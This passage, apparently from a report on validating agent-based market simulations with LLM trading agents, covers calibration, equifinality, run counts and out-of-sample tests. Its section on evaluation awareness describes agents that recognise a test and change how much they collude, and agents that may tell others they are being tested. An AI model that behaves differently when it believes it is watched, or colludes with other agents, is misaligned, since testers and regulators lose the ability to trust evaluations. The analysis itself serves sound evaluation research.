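- herding, or adopting the style that most other agents used
- sensitivity to missed profits, or switching when the other style had earned more
- sensitivity to mispricing, or turning to company accounts when prices drifted away from value

For each tendency, Li and colleagues scored the 16 agents that had it and the 16 that did not. They did this with four LLMs and with a traditional model in which the agents followed written rules. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen agent with the tendency scored higher than one without it, so 50% means the prompt or rule made no difference.

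| Agents | Loss aversion | Herding | Missed profits | Mispricing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 84% | 55% | 68% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 79% | 54% | 59% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 76% | 55% | 51% | 47% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 79% | 68% | 51% | 51% |
| Written rules | 78% | 81% | 93% | 72% |

The written rules produced a statistically significant effect for all four tendencies, so the tests could detect them. Loss aversion was the only tendency with a significant effect in every LLM. Herding was significant only for Qwen and missed profits only for GPT-4o mini, both with a p-value of 0.04, and mispricing was not significant for any LLM. The results for herding and missed profits are weak evidence, because twelve independent tests would produce two or more p-values below 0.05 about 12% of the time even if the prompts had no effect on herding, missed profits or mispricing.

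The LLMs in the study were already old when it appeared in 2026, and newer ones may follow such prompts better. The agents also traded at recorded prices, so they could not move the market or cause a crash. Even so, a modeller who tells simulated investors to follow the crowd should check that they do before concluding anything from a run without a panic.

### Agents that recognise a test

Even an exact copy of a deployed agent may behave differently if it can tell that the market is fake. An AI model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. Designers can easily leave clues by accident, such as invented company names or prices that are all round numbers. In one of Hu and colleagues' tasks, a customer was returning an order delivered in November 2023, but GPT-5.2, which was simulating the environment, treated the year as 2026.

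Agents that suspect they are being tested can bias the results in either direction. They may avoid anything that looks like misconduct. If agents would collude in 30% of real markets, but recognise the test in 40% of simulated ones and then collude only 10% of the time, the simulation will show collusion in 22% of runs, which understates the danger. But agents may also treat an obvious simulation as a game in which nobody gets hurt. If they would collude in 5% of real markets, but in 20% of the simulated ones they recognise, the same 40% recognition rate will produce collusion in 11% of runs, more than twice the true rate.

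The problem grows with the number of agents. If each of ten agents has an independent 10% chance of recognising the test, at least one will do so in 65% of runs, and that agent may tell the others.

Testers cannot easily measure whether an agent knows it is being tested. They can search its written reasoning for mentions of a test, but Reid and colleagues warn that such reasoning may not reflect how the model produced its output, so an agent that never mentions a test may still have noticed one. Testers can also ask a model whether a transcript comes from a test, but a correct answer does not show that recognizing a test would change the model's behavior. A rate of awareness that a developer measures on one set of tests may not apply to another, because the clues differ.

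A more direct method is to run the same scenario with and without the suspected clues and compare what the agents do. But removing clues means changing the text, and the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment showed that changing the format alone can transform an agent's behaviour. Testers therefore need several wordings of both versions, and should attribute a difference to awareness only if it is clearly larger than the differences between wordings of the same version.

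### How many runs are enough

LLM agents can behave differently each time, so one run without a failure proves little. If each run independently fails with probability p, the chance that 300 runs all pass is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This is 4.9% when p is 1%, so 300 runs without a failure put the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 1% per run. When no run fails, dividing 3 by the number of runs approximates this limit, which is about 10% for 30 runs and 0.1% for 3,000.

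The limit applies only to the scenarios the runs came from. If the testers wrote ten scenarios and ran each one 30 times, and the failure depends entirely on the scenario, they have only ten independent observations and the limit is 26%. The limit also doesn't account for mistakes that all the runs share. For example, if the program understates how far a sale moves the price, more runs will not reveal the error.

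The meaning of a 1% limit depends on what each run represents. If each run is one ordinary trading day, the limit allows two or three failures in a year of 250 trading days. If each run starts on a day when bad news has just taken 3% off the share price, which happens to similar shares one year in ten, the limit is about 0.1% a year, provided crashes happen only after such news. Reid and colleagues recommend deliberately stressing the system to find rare failures, because ordinary conditions may never produce them, however often testers repeat the run.

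Testers also have to recognise a failure when it happens. They often use an LLM to read the transcripts, and Reid and colleagues advise checking its verdicts against those of human readers whenever the system or the LLM changes. If the LLM misses one failure in five, 300 runs with no detected failures give an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1.25% instead of 1%.

Repeated attempts weaken the result much more. Suppose a team adjusts the prompt after each failure and starts a new series of 300 runs, but the adjustments don't help and the true failure rate stays at 1%. Each series has a 4.9% chance of finishing without a failure, but the chance that at least one of ten series does so is about 40%. A team that reports only that series will make the system look safer than it is.

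To allow for differences between simulation and deployment, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor. If no run failed, the observed rate is zero and multiplying it has no effect, so it makes more sense to multiply the upper limit on the rate. A factor of five would turn a limit of 1% into 5%. Reid and colleagues advise larger factors for complex real-world settings but give no formula, so choosing the factor is a matter of judgement.

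All these calculations concern a failure that the testers know to look for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method for calculating an upper limit on the probability that the next session with an AI system will show a new kind of failure. The method extends a technique for estimating the probability that the next animal a biologist sees will belong to a new species. If new species keep turning up, there are probably many more to find. The limit remains valid however often the testers check it, so they can stop as soon as it is low enough.

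Li and colleagues tried the method on records of real coding-agent sessions, which they had sorted into 538 kinds of failure. The chance of finding a new kind was about 15% at the start. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to establish with 95% confidence that this chance had fallen below 10%. When they had an LLM do most of the labelling and checked only a sample of its labels, the number of reliable labels they needed fell from 3,045 to 896, but the number of sessions rose to 8,943.

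The guarantee holds only if the test sessions are independent draws from the situations the system will meet in use, or differ from them in a known and limited way. The failure labels must also be correct, or the testers must check enough of them to allow for errors. The testers need a consistent rule for deciding whether a failure is new.

The assumption about the test sessions is the hardest to meet when studying failures that have never occurred, because nobody knows how often the conditions for them will arise. Li and colleagues also leave groups of interacting agents to future work. A modeller could treat a whole simulated market as one session, but with fifty agents in each, 3,045 sessions would require 152,250 agent runs. Even then, she could put an upper limit only on the chance of a new kind of failure, not on the damage it could do. As Li and colleagues note, sampling cannot put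 an upper limit on expected harm if an event too rare to appear in any sample could cause arbitrarily large harm.

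## Calibrate to known regularities and see what that leaves open

Even if every simulated agent behaves like its deployed counterpart, the simulation still contains numbers that nobody can look up, such as how far one sale moves the price. The modeller has to calibrate these numbers, but she has no crash to match, so she uses stylized facts, which are broad statistical regularities that appear in many data sets. Rama Cont documented the standard ones for financial markets in 2001, and *Persona-Trained Monte Carlo* (2026), a preprint on simulated trading, lists three of them. Extreme price moves are far more common than under a bell-shaped distribution, large moves tend to cluster, and the clustering fades slowly.

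*Validation of Agent-Based Models in Economics and Finance* (Fagiolo, Guerini and colleagues, 2017) describes a scale from 0 to 3 for how closely a model matches the data. A level 0 model is a caricature. At level 1 the overall patterns look right, at level 2 they agree with the data numerically, and at level 3 the behaviour of individual agents agrees numerically too. Economists can usually publish an agent-based model at level 1. Steinbacher, Raddant and colleagues (2021) complain in *Advances in the agent-based modeling of economic and social behavior* that validation against stylized facts too often stays rudimentary.

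### Turn the regularities into numbers

A common way to reach level 2 is the method of simulated moments. A moment here is a statistic that summarises the data, such as an average or a measure of spread. The modeller follows five steps:

1. Choose the stylized facts and express each one as a moment. For extreme price moves she might use kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell-shaped distribution and higher when extreme moves are common.
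2. Calculate the moments from the real data.
3. Choose trial values for the parameters, run the simulation many times with different random seeds, and average the simulated moments.
4. Measure the weighted distance between the real and simulated moments.
5. Repeat with other parameter values and keep those with the smallest distance.

The distance is

D(θ) = [m − s(θ)]ᵀ W [m − s(θ)]

where θ stands for the parameters, m is the list of real moments, s(θ) is the list of simulated ones, and W is a table of weights. In the simplest case each moment has its own weight, and D(θ) is the sum of the squared differences, each multiplied by its weight. A natural weight is one divided by the square of the moment's sampling error, so that a statistic the data pin down poorly counts for less.

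In an invented example, the modeller is deciding whether a sale moves the price by 0.1 points or by 0.2.

| Moment | Real data | Sampling error | Simulated, 0.1 points | Simulated, 0.2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of daily price moves, % | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Kurtosis | 8 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Correlation between the sizes of moves on successive days | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

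With these weights, the distance is 1 + 2.25 + 0.25 = 3.5 for 0.1 points and 4 + 0.25 + 1 = 5.25 for 0.2 points, so she chooses 0.1. If she gave every moment the same weight, kurtosis would dominate the distance because its values are largest, and she would choose 0.2. She would also choose 0.2 if she kept the original weights but left out the standard deviation. In the market of fifty agents described earlier, the choice between 0.1 and 0.2 points was the difference between a fall of 3.1% and a fall of 13%.

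Fagiolo and colleagues list the arbitrary choice of moments as one of the method's three main drawbacks, and they report a test by Francesco Lamperti that shows how much the choice matters. He took groups of 9 or 12 simple statistical models, treated each model in turn as the real system, and checked how often a given measure of distance identified the model that had produced the data. Comparing variances identified the right model in 17% to 33% of cases, depending on the group, while Lamperti's own measure did so in 67% to 100%. His measure converts each series into a few symbols for high and low values and compares how often each short sequence of symbols occurs. The sequences preserve the order of events, which a variance ignores.

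The other drawbacks are that the modeller can rarely solve for the minimum exactly, so she has to search for it by trial, and that the search takes a great deal of computing, especially with LLM agents. If 100 agents each make one decision a day for 250 days, a single run takes 25,000 decisions, and 30 runs at each of 1,000 trial settings take 750 million. One way to reduce the computing is to train a surrogate, a fast statistical approximation of the simulation, on a small number of runs. Fagiolo and colleagues report that a surrogate for a model of economic growth classified more than 80% of parameter combinations correctly. That is good enough for a first search, but the misclassified combinations could include the few crash-prone settings a modeller is looking for.

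### Keep every setting that the record allows

For a modeller studying a failure that has never occurred, the full range of settings that fit the record is usually more useful than the single best fit. In *Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models*, Fagiolo, Windrum and Moneta compare several ways of using data to narrow that range.

In indirect calibration, the modeller starts from stylized facts, makes the agents' behaviour as realistic as the evidence permits, and discards every parameter combination that conflicts with the facts. She then studies the remaining combinations to learn what causes the regularities. One group of economists did this with the Beveridge curve, the tendency of unemployment to be low when job vacancies are high. The main weakness is that a general fact rules out few combinations. If nearly every setting of a market model produces fat tails, for example, requiring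 fat tails eliminates almost none of them.

The history-friendly approach replaces general facts with the detailed history of one industry. Its developers modelled the computer industry's move from mainframes to personal computers, using company records, case studies and anecdotes to set the agents' rules and starting conditions. Fagiolo, Windrum and Moneta object that this model captured one company, IBM, more than an industry, and that a great many combinations of parameters can produce the same history, so the history cannot identify the correct one. A history without the failure can show how trading agents spread through a market and what rules they met there, but it also contains no information about parts of the market that were never active.

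Bayesian calibration gives each setting a probability. The modeller starts with a prior, her probabilities before seeing the data, and updates them according to how well each setting accounts for the record. Suppose she initially thinks 0.1 and 0.2 points are equally likely, and the simulation produces a record like the real one in 30% of runs with 0.1 and 20% of runs with 0.2. The probabilities then become 60% and 40%. If she reported only the best estimate, 0.1, she would hide the 40% chance that the more dangerous value is right. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) recommends Bayesian methods for agent-based models because they show the range of possible causes of the overall behaviour.

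The percentages in the example come from counting runs because modellers usually cannot write down a formula for the probability that an agent-based model produces a given record, as *Large Population Models* (2025) explains. Claudia Werker and Thomas Brenner use a similar count in their version of the method. They start with wide ranges where good data are lacking, discard the poor settings, and look for what the remaining ones have in common. If every remaining setting produces a crash, the crash does not depend on which of them is chosen.

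Fagiolo and colleagues warn that when the data are uninformative, a result can get its definite shape from the prior. Publishing both lets readers see how much the data contributed to the result.

Calibration can also influence what modellers build. Fagiolo, Windrum and Moneta point out that researchers tend to include whatever they can measure and leave out the rest, and that statistical offices mostly collect data that established theories call for. Exchanges record prices and volumes, so a market model will represent those carefully, but it may leave out which firms' agents run on the same LLM because nobody has recorded it.

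### Allow for the model's own error

Choosing among parameter values assumes that one of them is right, but the structure of the model may be wrong whatever the values. In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001) added a separate term for this error. Their equation is

z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

or data = model + discrepancy + noise. An observation z, made under known conditions x, is the sum of the model's output η at the true parameter values θ, the model discrepancy δ, and random measurement error ε. The discrepancy is the error that remains in a model even at its best parameter values, because its structure is wrong or incomplete.

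O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, shows what happens when a modeller leaves δ out. The example is a machine that turns effort into work, modelled as work = β × effort. At low effort the true value of β is 0.65, but the real machine loses more to friction as effort rises, so its output at effort x is 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). Fitting the model to 11 observations at efforts between 2 and 6 gives an estimate for β of 0.533 (standard deviation 0.023), and fitting it to 91 observations gives 0.528 (standard deviation 0.007). The extra data reduced the uncertainty without bringing the estimate closer to the true value, which is about 5 standard deviations from the first estimate and 17 from the second.

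The error grows when she predicts beyond the data. With unlimited observations at efforts up to 4, the estimate settles at 0.565. At an effort of 6, the line predicts 3.39 units of work and the machine produces 3.0, so the prediction is 13% too high. At an effort of 20, the line predicts 11.3 and the machine produces 6.5.

Adding a discrepancy term solves only part of this problem. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) modelled the discrepancy in the same example as an unknown smooth curve. Predictions within the range of the data became correct, but the estimate of β still missed the true value, because the data reveal only the sum of the model and its discrepancy. At an effort of 4, for example, the machine produces 2.17 units. With β at 0.65 the line gives 2.6 and the discrepancy is −0.43, while with β at 0.5 the line gives 2.0 and the discrepancy is +0.17. Both match the output exactly, and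 the same holds at every other level of effort. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) argues more generally that Kennedy and O'Hagan's equation cannot identify the parameters, and that using it can lead to unreasonable estimates.

Outside knowledge of how the model is wrong helps. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true value of β only when they added realistic assumptions about the discrepancy, for instance that it is zero at no effort and becomes more negative as effort rises. To predict beyond the data, the modeller needs such knowledge about conditions she has not observed, which O'Hagan calls "seriously challenging".

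In the share market, the most likely discrepancy is that buyers withdraw when the price is falling, so each sale moves the price further than it would on a calm day. A modeller who ignores this will include any slight effect from mild days in her estimate of a sale's usual impact and miss the larger effect on worse days. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding a discrepancy term when the errors that remain after calibration vary smoothly with the conditions. She can therefore plot her model's errors against the size of the day's fall. If the model underestimates larger falls by increasing amounts, she has evidence of the problem before any crash. Even without such a trend, she can assume that a sale moves the price at least as far in a falling market as in a calm one, and report a range of results starting from the calm value.

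### Two markets with the same past

Equifinality, where several models fit the same data, can hide a crash even when the model has no discrepancy. In an invented market of 100 agents, each agent sells once the price has fallen by its threshold, and each sale lowers the price by 0.1 points. In version A, the thresholds rise from 1% to 20.8% in steps of 0.2 points. In version B, the first 15 agents have the same thresholds as in A, from 1% to 3.8%, but the other 85 all have a threshold of 4%, perhaps because they run on the same LLM and accepted the limit it suggested.

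Bad news then lowers the price by 2% or 3%. In each round, every agent whose threshold has been reached sells, and the price falls by 0.1 points per sale. The table gives the number of sales in each round and the total fall by the end of it.

| Round | 2% shock, A and B | 3% shock, A | 3% shock, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 sales, 2.6% | 11 sales, 4.1% | 11 sales, 4.1% |
| 2 | 3 sales, 2.9% | 5 sales, 4.6% | 89 sales, 13.0% |
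| 3 | 1 sale, 3.0% | 3 sales, 4.9% | nobody left to sell |
| 4 | 1 sale, 3.1% | 1 sale, 5.0% | |
| 5 | no sales | 1 sale, 5.1% | |
| 6 | | no sales | |

After the 2% shock, the price fall stops at 3.1% in both versions, because the next agent sells only at 3.2%. After the 3% shock, the first eleven sales bring the fall to 4.1%. In version A, that triggers only five more agents, and the selling stops at a fall of 5.1%. In version B, it triggers 89 more, and the price ends 13% down.

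The versions give identical results for every shock smaller than 2.5%. A 2.4% shock ends at 3.9% in both, just short of the shared threshold, but a 2.5% shock ends at 4.1% in version A and 12.5% in version B. A modeller whose records contain only smaller shocks could calibrate either version to them perfectly. Ten more years of calm data would not help her choose between them, and both would pass an out-of-sample test on that data. Even a log of every sale would not help, because the same 15 agents would be the only sellers in both versions, at the same prices. She needs to know whether the other 85 agents would act together, but they do nothing in the calm data.

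She could ask the owners of 20 agents chosen at random which LLM their agents use. If 17 named the same one, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all agents using it would be roughly 62% to 97%. Even at the low end of that range, if those 62 agents shared the 4% threshold and the rest were spread out as in version A, the 3% shock would turn into a fall of 10.7%. She would still have to check the thresholds, because owners of agents that run on the same LLM may have set different limits. She could do this by reading the agents' instructions or by running copies of the agents in a simulated fall.

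Equifinality is common in serious models too, not only in the toy 100-agent market. According to *Persona-Trained Monte Carlo*, models built on entirely different principles all reproduce Cont's stylized facts. In some, traders have rational expectations and the modeller adds carefully chosen noise. In others, traders have no intelligence, and in others still, they switch between strategies.

*Optimizing Objective Model Calibration Approaches using Single Column Models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers ran a climate model with its default settings, treated the output as observations, and tried to recover the settings from it. The four best matches reproduced the clouds almost exactly, but their parameter values differed substantially from one another and from the true ones. The parameters of even a very simple model can be hard to recover. *Bias and Identifiability in the Bounded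 Confidence Model* (2025) finds this for a model of opinion in which people are influenced only by views close to their own, and the difficulty raises concerns about more complex models in economics and biology.

### Match more patterns, and the causes behind them

One partial answer is pattern-oriented modelling, a strategy that the ecologist Volker Grimm and his colleagues developed. The modeller chooses several patterns, at levels from the individual to the whole system, and rejects any version of the model that fails to reproduce them all at once. Few versions can do this, even though each pattern may be easy to match alone.

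*Multi-objective Bayesian inference in an agent-based model of zebrafish patterns* (2026) shows the effect in a simulation of the cells that form a zebrafish's stripes. The two parameters being estimated govern how one type of pigment cell forms. Fitting the model to the adult pattern of normal fish identified one parameter but left a wide range of values for the other. Fitting it to mutant fish, whose patterns differ, left other ranges open. The ranges overlapped in a small area that contained the true values, and combining four patterns identified both parameters. Because the true values were known, the study shows what the method can do when the model's structure is right.

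The mutant fish suggest a test for markets. In version B, if the 85 agents run on the same LLM and also place ordinary orders, most of the market's automated trading should stop when that LLM's provider has an outage. Hardly anything would change in a market whose agents use many different LLMs. An outage on a calm day could therefore distinguish two markets that match on all the price data, but ten more statistics on calm prices would not.

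*Persona-Trained Monte Carlo* similarly argues that matching the behaviour of individual agents reduces equifinality, because fewer mechanisms can reproduce the fine detail, but does not eliminate it. The 85 agents that never sell on calm days show why some equifinality remains.

Another partial answer is to compare the causes at work in the simulation with those in the real system. Guerini and Moneta (2016), in *A Method for Agent-Based Models Validation*, argue that reproducing statistical regularities is weak validation because many causal structures can generate the same ones. For example, sales and price falls occur together if selling drives the price down, but also if bad news independently causes both. Slowing the agents down would limit the damage only if selling drives the price down.

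Guerini and Moneta first put the real and simulated data into the same form and check that the simulated series are stable enough to analyse. They then fit the same kind of statistical model to each dataset, using equations that predict each variable from the recent values of all the variables. They apply a search algorithm to the prediction errors to work out which variables influence which within the same period. Finally, they count how many of the causal links in the real data also appear in the simulated data, with the same sign or a similar size.

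Guerini and Moneta applied this to an agent-based model of a national economy, comparing it with US data for 1959 to 2014. Depending on the statistical technique, the model reproduced the sign of 65% to 80% of the links, and both the sign and the size of 59% to 73%. Random guessing would get roughly half of the signs right, so the match is respectable but far from complete. The comparison is still more informative than matching another average, because a model can fail it even when its statistics look right.

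One of the method's search algorithms assumes that variables do not influence each other in both directions within a single period. In a chain of sales, sales and prices do influence each other, and with daily data the whole chain falls within one period. The modeller would need data by the minute or second to put each sale and the price move it causes in separate periods. The algorithm also assumes that no unmeasured factor influences several of the measured variables, but a shared LLM is such a factor unless someone has done the survey. Since versions A and B produce identical data after small shocks, the method would estimate the same causal structure for both from those data.

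The decision determines how much of this uncertainty the modeller has to remove. Windrum, Fagiolo and Moneta (2007) report a referee's suggestion that validation has succeeded for a given policy question if every model consistent with the data leads to the same answer. If an exchange wants to know whether a 2% shock could lower the price by 10%, the answer is no under both version A and version B, so it doesn't matter which is right. For a 3% shock the answers differ, and the survey is worth its cost.

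## Test against data the model has not seen

Calibration could not distinguish between the two versions of the 100-agent market, because both fitted the same data from a calm period. An out-of-sample test is stricter, because it compares a model's output with data that the modeller did not use to build or calibrate it. There are three main types of out-of-sample test, which differ in how much the modeller could have known about the outcome beforehand.

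### Held-back data, past episodes and registered forecasts

The easiest way to test a model on unseen data is to hold back part of the record. A modeller with ten years of prices might calibrate on the first seven and predict the last three. She should split the record by date, because neighbouring days resemble one another and a random split would put near-copies of the test days into the calibration data. If the model passes, it has probably captured lasting regularities and not just accidents of the first seven years. But if neither part of the record contains a crash, the test gives almost no evidence about how well the model simulates one.

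The modeller can also re-run a past episode by starting the simulation in the conditions before the event, applying the known trigger, and comparing the result with what happened. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona describe a model that reproduced the Washington, D.C. housing market from 1997 to 2009, including the bubble that preceded the financial crisis. Its builders then tested what would have stopped the bubble, and found that stricter limits on loan size relative to house value would have worked much better than higher interest rates. Another model matched the recovery of jobs and industries in Louisiana for a year after Hurricane Katrina.

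Simulating a past crisis tests mechanisms that are inactive in calm periods, so a modeller can learn more about an unseen failure from it than from held-back calm data. Unassuming Economist's *Forecasting economic crises* quotes a study by Cars Hommes and Sebastian Poledna of how well an agent-based model could forecast the 2008 recession, the euro area's debt crisis and the COVID-19 slump. They argue that standard models usually rely on a linear approximation of the economy around a steady state, which removes the feedback loops through which crises emerge. They may be right, but the drawback of testing on past crises is hindsight. Anyone building a model of 2008 today knows that the banks mattered and will include them, whereas a modeller in 2006 had to guess whether to.

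A registered forecast removes hindsight, because the modeller publishes the prediction, with its inputs and a date, before the outcome is known. She can't usefully register a forecast of a crash that may never come, but she can register what her model implies for smaller events. Suppose she predicts how far the share will fall after each of the next five pieces of bad news, and a wrong model would get each one right 30% of the time. It would get all five right about one time in 400. This test works only if the wrong model would predict something different. The two versions of the 100-agent market make the same predictions for small shocks, so the test can't distinguish them.

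### Ten years of forecasts for Austria

Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023) tested a model of the Austrian economy in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*. Each agent in the model stands for one real person, firm or public body. Firms and households follow simple rules and form expectations by extrapolating past growth and inflation. Poledna and colleagues took most of the parameters directly from census and business data, government statistics and national accounts, or calculated them from accounting identities, which left little room to tune the model to fit the data.

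They set the model to the state of the economy in each of 39 quarters, from early 2010 to late 2019. From each starting point they ran it 500 times, for up to three years ahead, and averaged the runs. They compared the result with four other kinds of forecast:

- an autoregression (AR), which predicts growth only from its own latest value
- a vector autoregression (VAR), which predicts several economic variables from the latest values of all of them
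- a vector error correction model (VECM), which resembles a VAR but also assumes that some of the variables return to a stable long-run relationship
- a DSGE model, the type that central banks commonly use, in which households and firms plan ahead rationally

The table gives the approximate typical error, in percentage points, of forecasts of GDP, the total output of the economy. The figures for the VECM, DSGE and agent-based models are calculated from the percentage differences that Poledna and colleagues report.

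| Forecast horizon | AR | VAR | VECM | DSGE | Agent-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One year | 1.3 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Two years | 2.1 | 4.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Three years | 2.9 | 5.8 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

At three years, the agent-based model's error in forecasting GDP is about half that of the VAR. But the AR, which contains no agents and almost no economics, does just as well, and the VECM has a smaller error than both, so the comparison mainly shows that the VAR forecast GDP badly. None of the differences in GDP error between the agent-based model and the VAR or AR is statistically significant. One reason is that the 39 starting points are not independent tests. Three-year forecasts from neighbouring quarters cover nearly the same period, and only three forecasts fit in the decade without overlapping.

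The forecasts also benefited from some hindsight. Poledna and colleagues used final, revised statistics. Austria also publishes its input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, four to five years late, so a forecaster in 2010 could not have had that year's table. Poledna and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that they mainly wanted to know how well the model fits the Austrian economy.

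Matching most of the standard models is still an achievement for a model with millions of agents, because critics had argued that agent-based models could reproduce any pattern but predict nothing. However, it is weak evidence that the model can predict a failure that has never occurred, because the test period starts after the 2009 recession and ends just before the pandemic, so it includes no collapse.

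Good forecasts may not show that the agents behave realistically. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026), a preprint, describes a much simpler model of Austria in which firms start up, compete and close. It reports comparable accuracy with about 183,000 times less simulation, and concludes that the accuracy comes mainly from the input-output table, whatever rules the agents follow. If that is correct, a modeller could give the agents quite different rules and forecast GDP equally well, even though an emergent failure depends on those rules.

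A model can also predict a total well but one of its components badly. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) reports tests of a successor to Poledna and colleagues' model on Austria from 2015 to 2018. The successor predicted household consumption well, but neither it nor the models it was compared with could predict investment.

### A forecast for a shock without precedent

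When the UK went into lockdown on 23 March 2020, economists had no comparable event in modern data. *Production networks and epidemic spreading* (2020), published on 21 May by a team in Oxford, forecast that GDP in the second quarter would be 21.5% lower than at the end of 2019. The official estimate later put the fall at 22.1%. The Bank of England had predicted about 30%, and the median forecast of other institutions and financial firms was 16.6%. The Oxford team took the lockdown as given and predicted only its effects.

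*In and out of lockdown* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2021) explains how the model works and examines whether its success was luck. The model has 55 industries, each represented by one firm, and runs one day at a time. An industry's daily output is the smallest of three quantities: what its available workers can make, what its stock of essential inputs allows, and what customers order. If a steel industry has workers for 90% of normal output, iron for 70% and orders for 80%, it produces 70%, and its customers then receive less steel.

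The team never fitted the model to a past lockdown, since there was none. It measured or estimated the separate parts of the problem instead:

- **Who could work.** A survey-based index gave the share of each industry's work that people could do from home, and a government list showed which industries were essential. If 40% of an industry's workers can work from home and 25% of its jobs are essential, the model removes 0.6 × 0.75 = 45% of its labour.
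- **What customers would stop buying.** The estimates came from a study of a hypothetical pandemic that the US Congressional Budget Office published in 2006.
- **Who supplies whom.** A 2014 input-output table gave the trade between the industries.
- **Which inputs are essential.** The research firm IHS Markit asked industry analysts whether production in each industry could continue for two months without each of its inputs.

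The last of these did the most to prevent a false prediction of collapse. Such models commonly assume that an industry needs all its inputs in fixed proportions. Steel companies buy restaurant meals, so closing the restaurants then eventually stops the steelworks. When Pichler and colleagues combined this assumption with the two most severe versions of the labour shortage, the simulated economy shrank by about 50%. The chain of failures came from one unrealistic rule, and asking people who knew the industries was enough to find the error.

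The team also re-ran the model under 30 combinations of assumptions, six for the labour shortage and five for how industries use inputs. Apart from the two collapses, errors in total output ranged from about 10 percentage points too high to 10 too low. The original forecast was off by 0.6 points. When the team kept its main assumptions but improved the data on stocks and the rule for consumption, the error rose to 2.5 points, so some of the original accuracy was luck.

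The forecast was also accurate partly because the team had used Italy's list of essential industries, which closed more of the economy than UK law did. Many British firms shut voluntarily, so applying the UK rules literally made the predicted recession much too mild under most of the assumptions about inputs. The Italian list happened to capture some of these voluntary closures.

Even a correct forecast from one team may partly result from selection. Suppose ten teams had each published a guess, spread evenly between 10% and 35%. The chance that at least one would land within 0.6 points of the truth is about 39%, and that team would get the attention.

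The results for individual industries are harder to explain by luck. Predicted and actual falls in output had a correlation of 0.75, weighted by industry size. The model correctly showed cement and plaster recovering when construction did. It also correctly showed scientific services losing business and public administration not losing it, though both had similarly small labour shortages. But the average error per industry was about 14 points in the original forecast, and some predictions were far off. The later version put car production at 63% of normal, when it was a little over 20%, and air transport at about 50%, when it was 3%. Pichler and colleagues suspect that voluntary closures and missing imported parts explain the error for cars. The model assumed that imports never run short.

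The successful 2020 forecast does not validate all of the model's other predictions. In another experiment, the team cut labour by 80% in repair and installation, which is less than half a percent of the economy, and total output fell by about half within a month. The same cut to a group of service industries six times as large reduced output by only 6%. No record contains a shortage confined to repair workers, and the 2020 forecast did not test this prediction. The prediction depends heavily on analysts' ratings of repairs as essential to many industries, so anyone relying on it would have to check those ratings and whether firms could find substitutes.

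### Weather that has never happened

Climate scientists have a method for estimating the chance of events more extreme than any on record. Thompson, Dunstone and colleagues called it UNSEEN ("unprecedented simulated extremes using ensembles") in *High risk of unprecedented UK rainfall in the current climate* (2017). Storms in the winter of 2013–14 had brought record rainfall to south-east England and flooded the Thames valley, and the researchers asked whether anyone could have anticipated this without an earlier example.

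They used a large ensemble, a set of many runs of the same climate model from slightly different starting conditions. Because small differences grow, each run produces a different winter that could have happened. Together the runs contain far more winters than the observations do. The simulated extremes are useful only if the model's ordinary weather is realistic, so the method begins with a test:

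1. Draw thousands of random samples from the simulated months, each as long as the observed record.
2. For every sample, calculate the mean, the standard deviation, the skewness (how lopsided the distribution is) and the kurtosis.
3. For each of the four statistics, find the range that contains the middle 95% of the samples.
4. Check that the observed value falls inside all four ranges.

If the real rainfall data could pass for one more sample from the model, the scientists then count how often the simulated rainfall beats the observed record. Thompson and colleagues estimated a 7% chance each winter that at least one month would break the record in south-east England, even after the record of 2013–14, and a 34% chance that at least one of several regions of England and Wales would break its record. If the 7% applies independently each winter, south-east England has about a 52% chance of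 a new record within ten years.

In *Using UNSEEN trends to detect decadal changes in 100-year precipitation extremes* (2020), Kelder, Müller and colleagues used archived seasonal forecasts and added tests of whether the runs were independent of one another and whether the model's rainfall drifted as a forecast went on. They estimated that in Svalbard, in the Arctic, a three-day rainfall expected once in 100 years in 1981 had become a roughly once-in-40-years event by 2015.

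The test of ordinary statistics is weakest for extremes, which matter most. With only 35 observations from a bell-shaped distribution, the sampling error of the kurtosis is about 0.8, when the true value is 3, so a model that makes extremes somewhat too common or too rare will often pass. The physics justifies trusting the model further. A record wet month has largely the same ingredients as an ordinary wet one, such as moist air and a run of Atlantic storms, and the model's equations for these are tested every day.

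### When ordinary data do not exercise the mechanism

A market modeller could copy the procedure by simulating thousands of years of trading, checking the four statistics against real prices and counting the crashes. Suppose bad news of 3% arrives in one year in ten, but the record contains only smaller shocks. Both versions of the 100-agent market would pass the test on shocks like those in the record. Over 1,000 simulated years, one would produce about a hundred falls of 13% and the other about a hundred of 5.1%. More runs would make each estimate more precise but would not show which was right.

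The method fails here because the failure belongs to another regime. It depends on agents that all sell after a 4% fall, and these agents do nothing in ordinary data. The same is true of buyers who leave a falling market, or of agents that start messaging one another only under pressure. Before using simulated extremes as a guide to real ones, a modeller should list the mechanisms that produce the failure and check whether each one operates in the test data. Any mechanism that does not appear there needs separate evidence.

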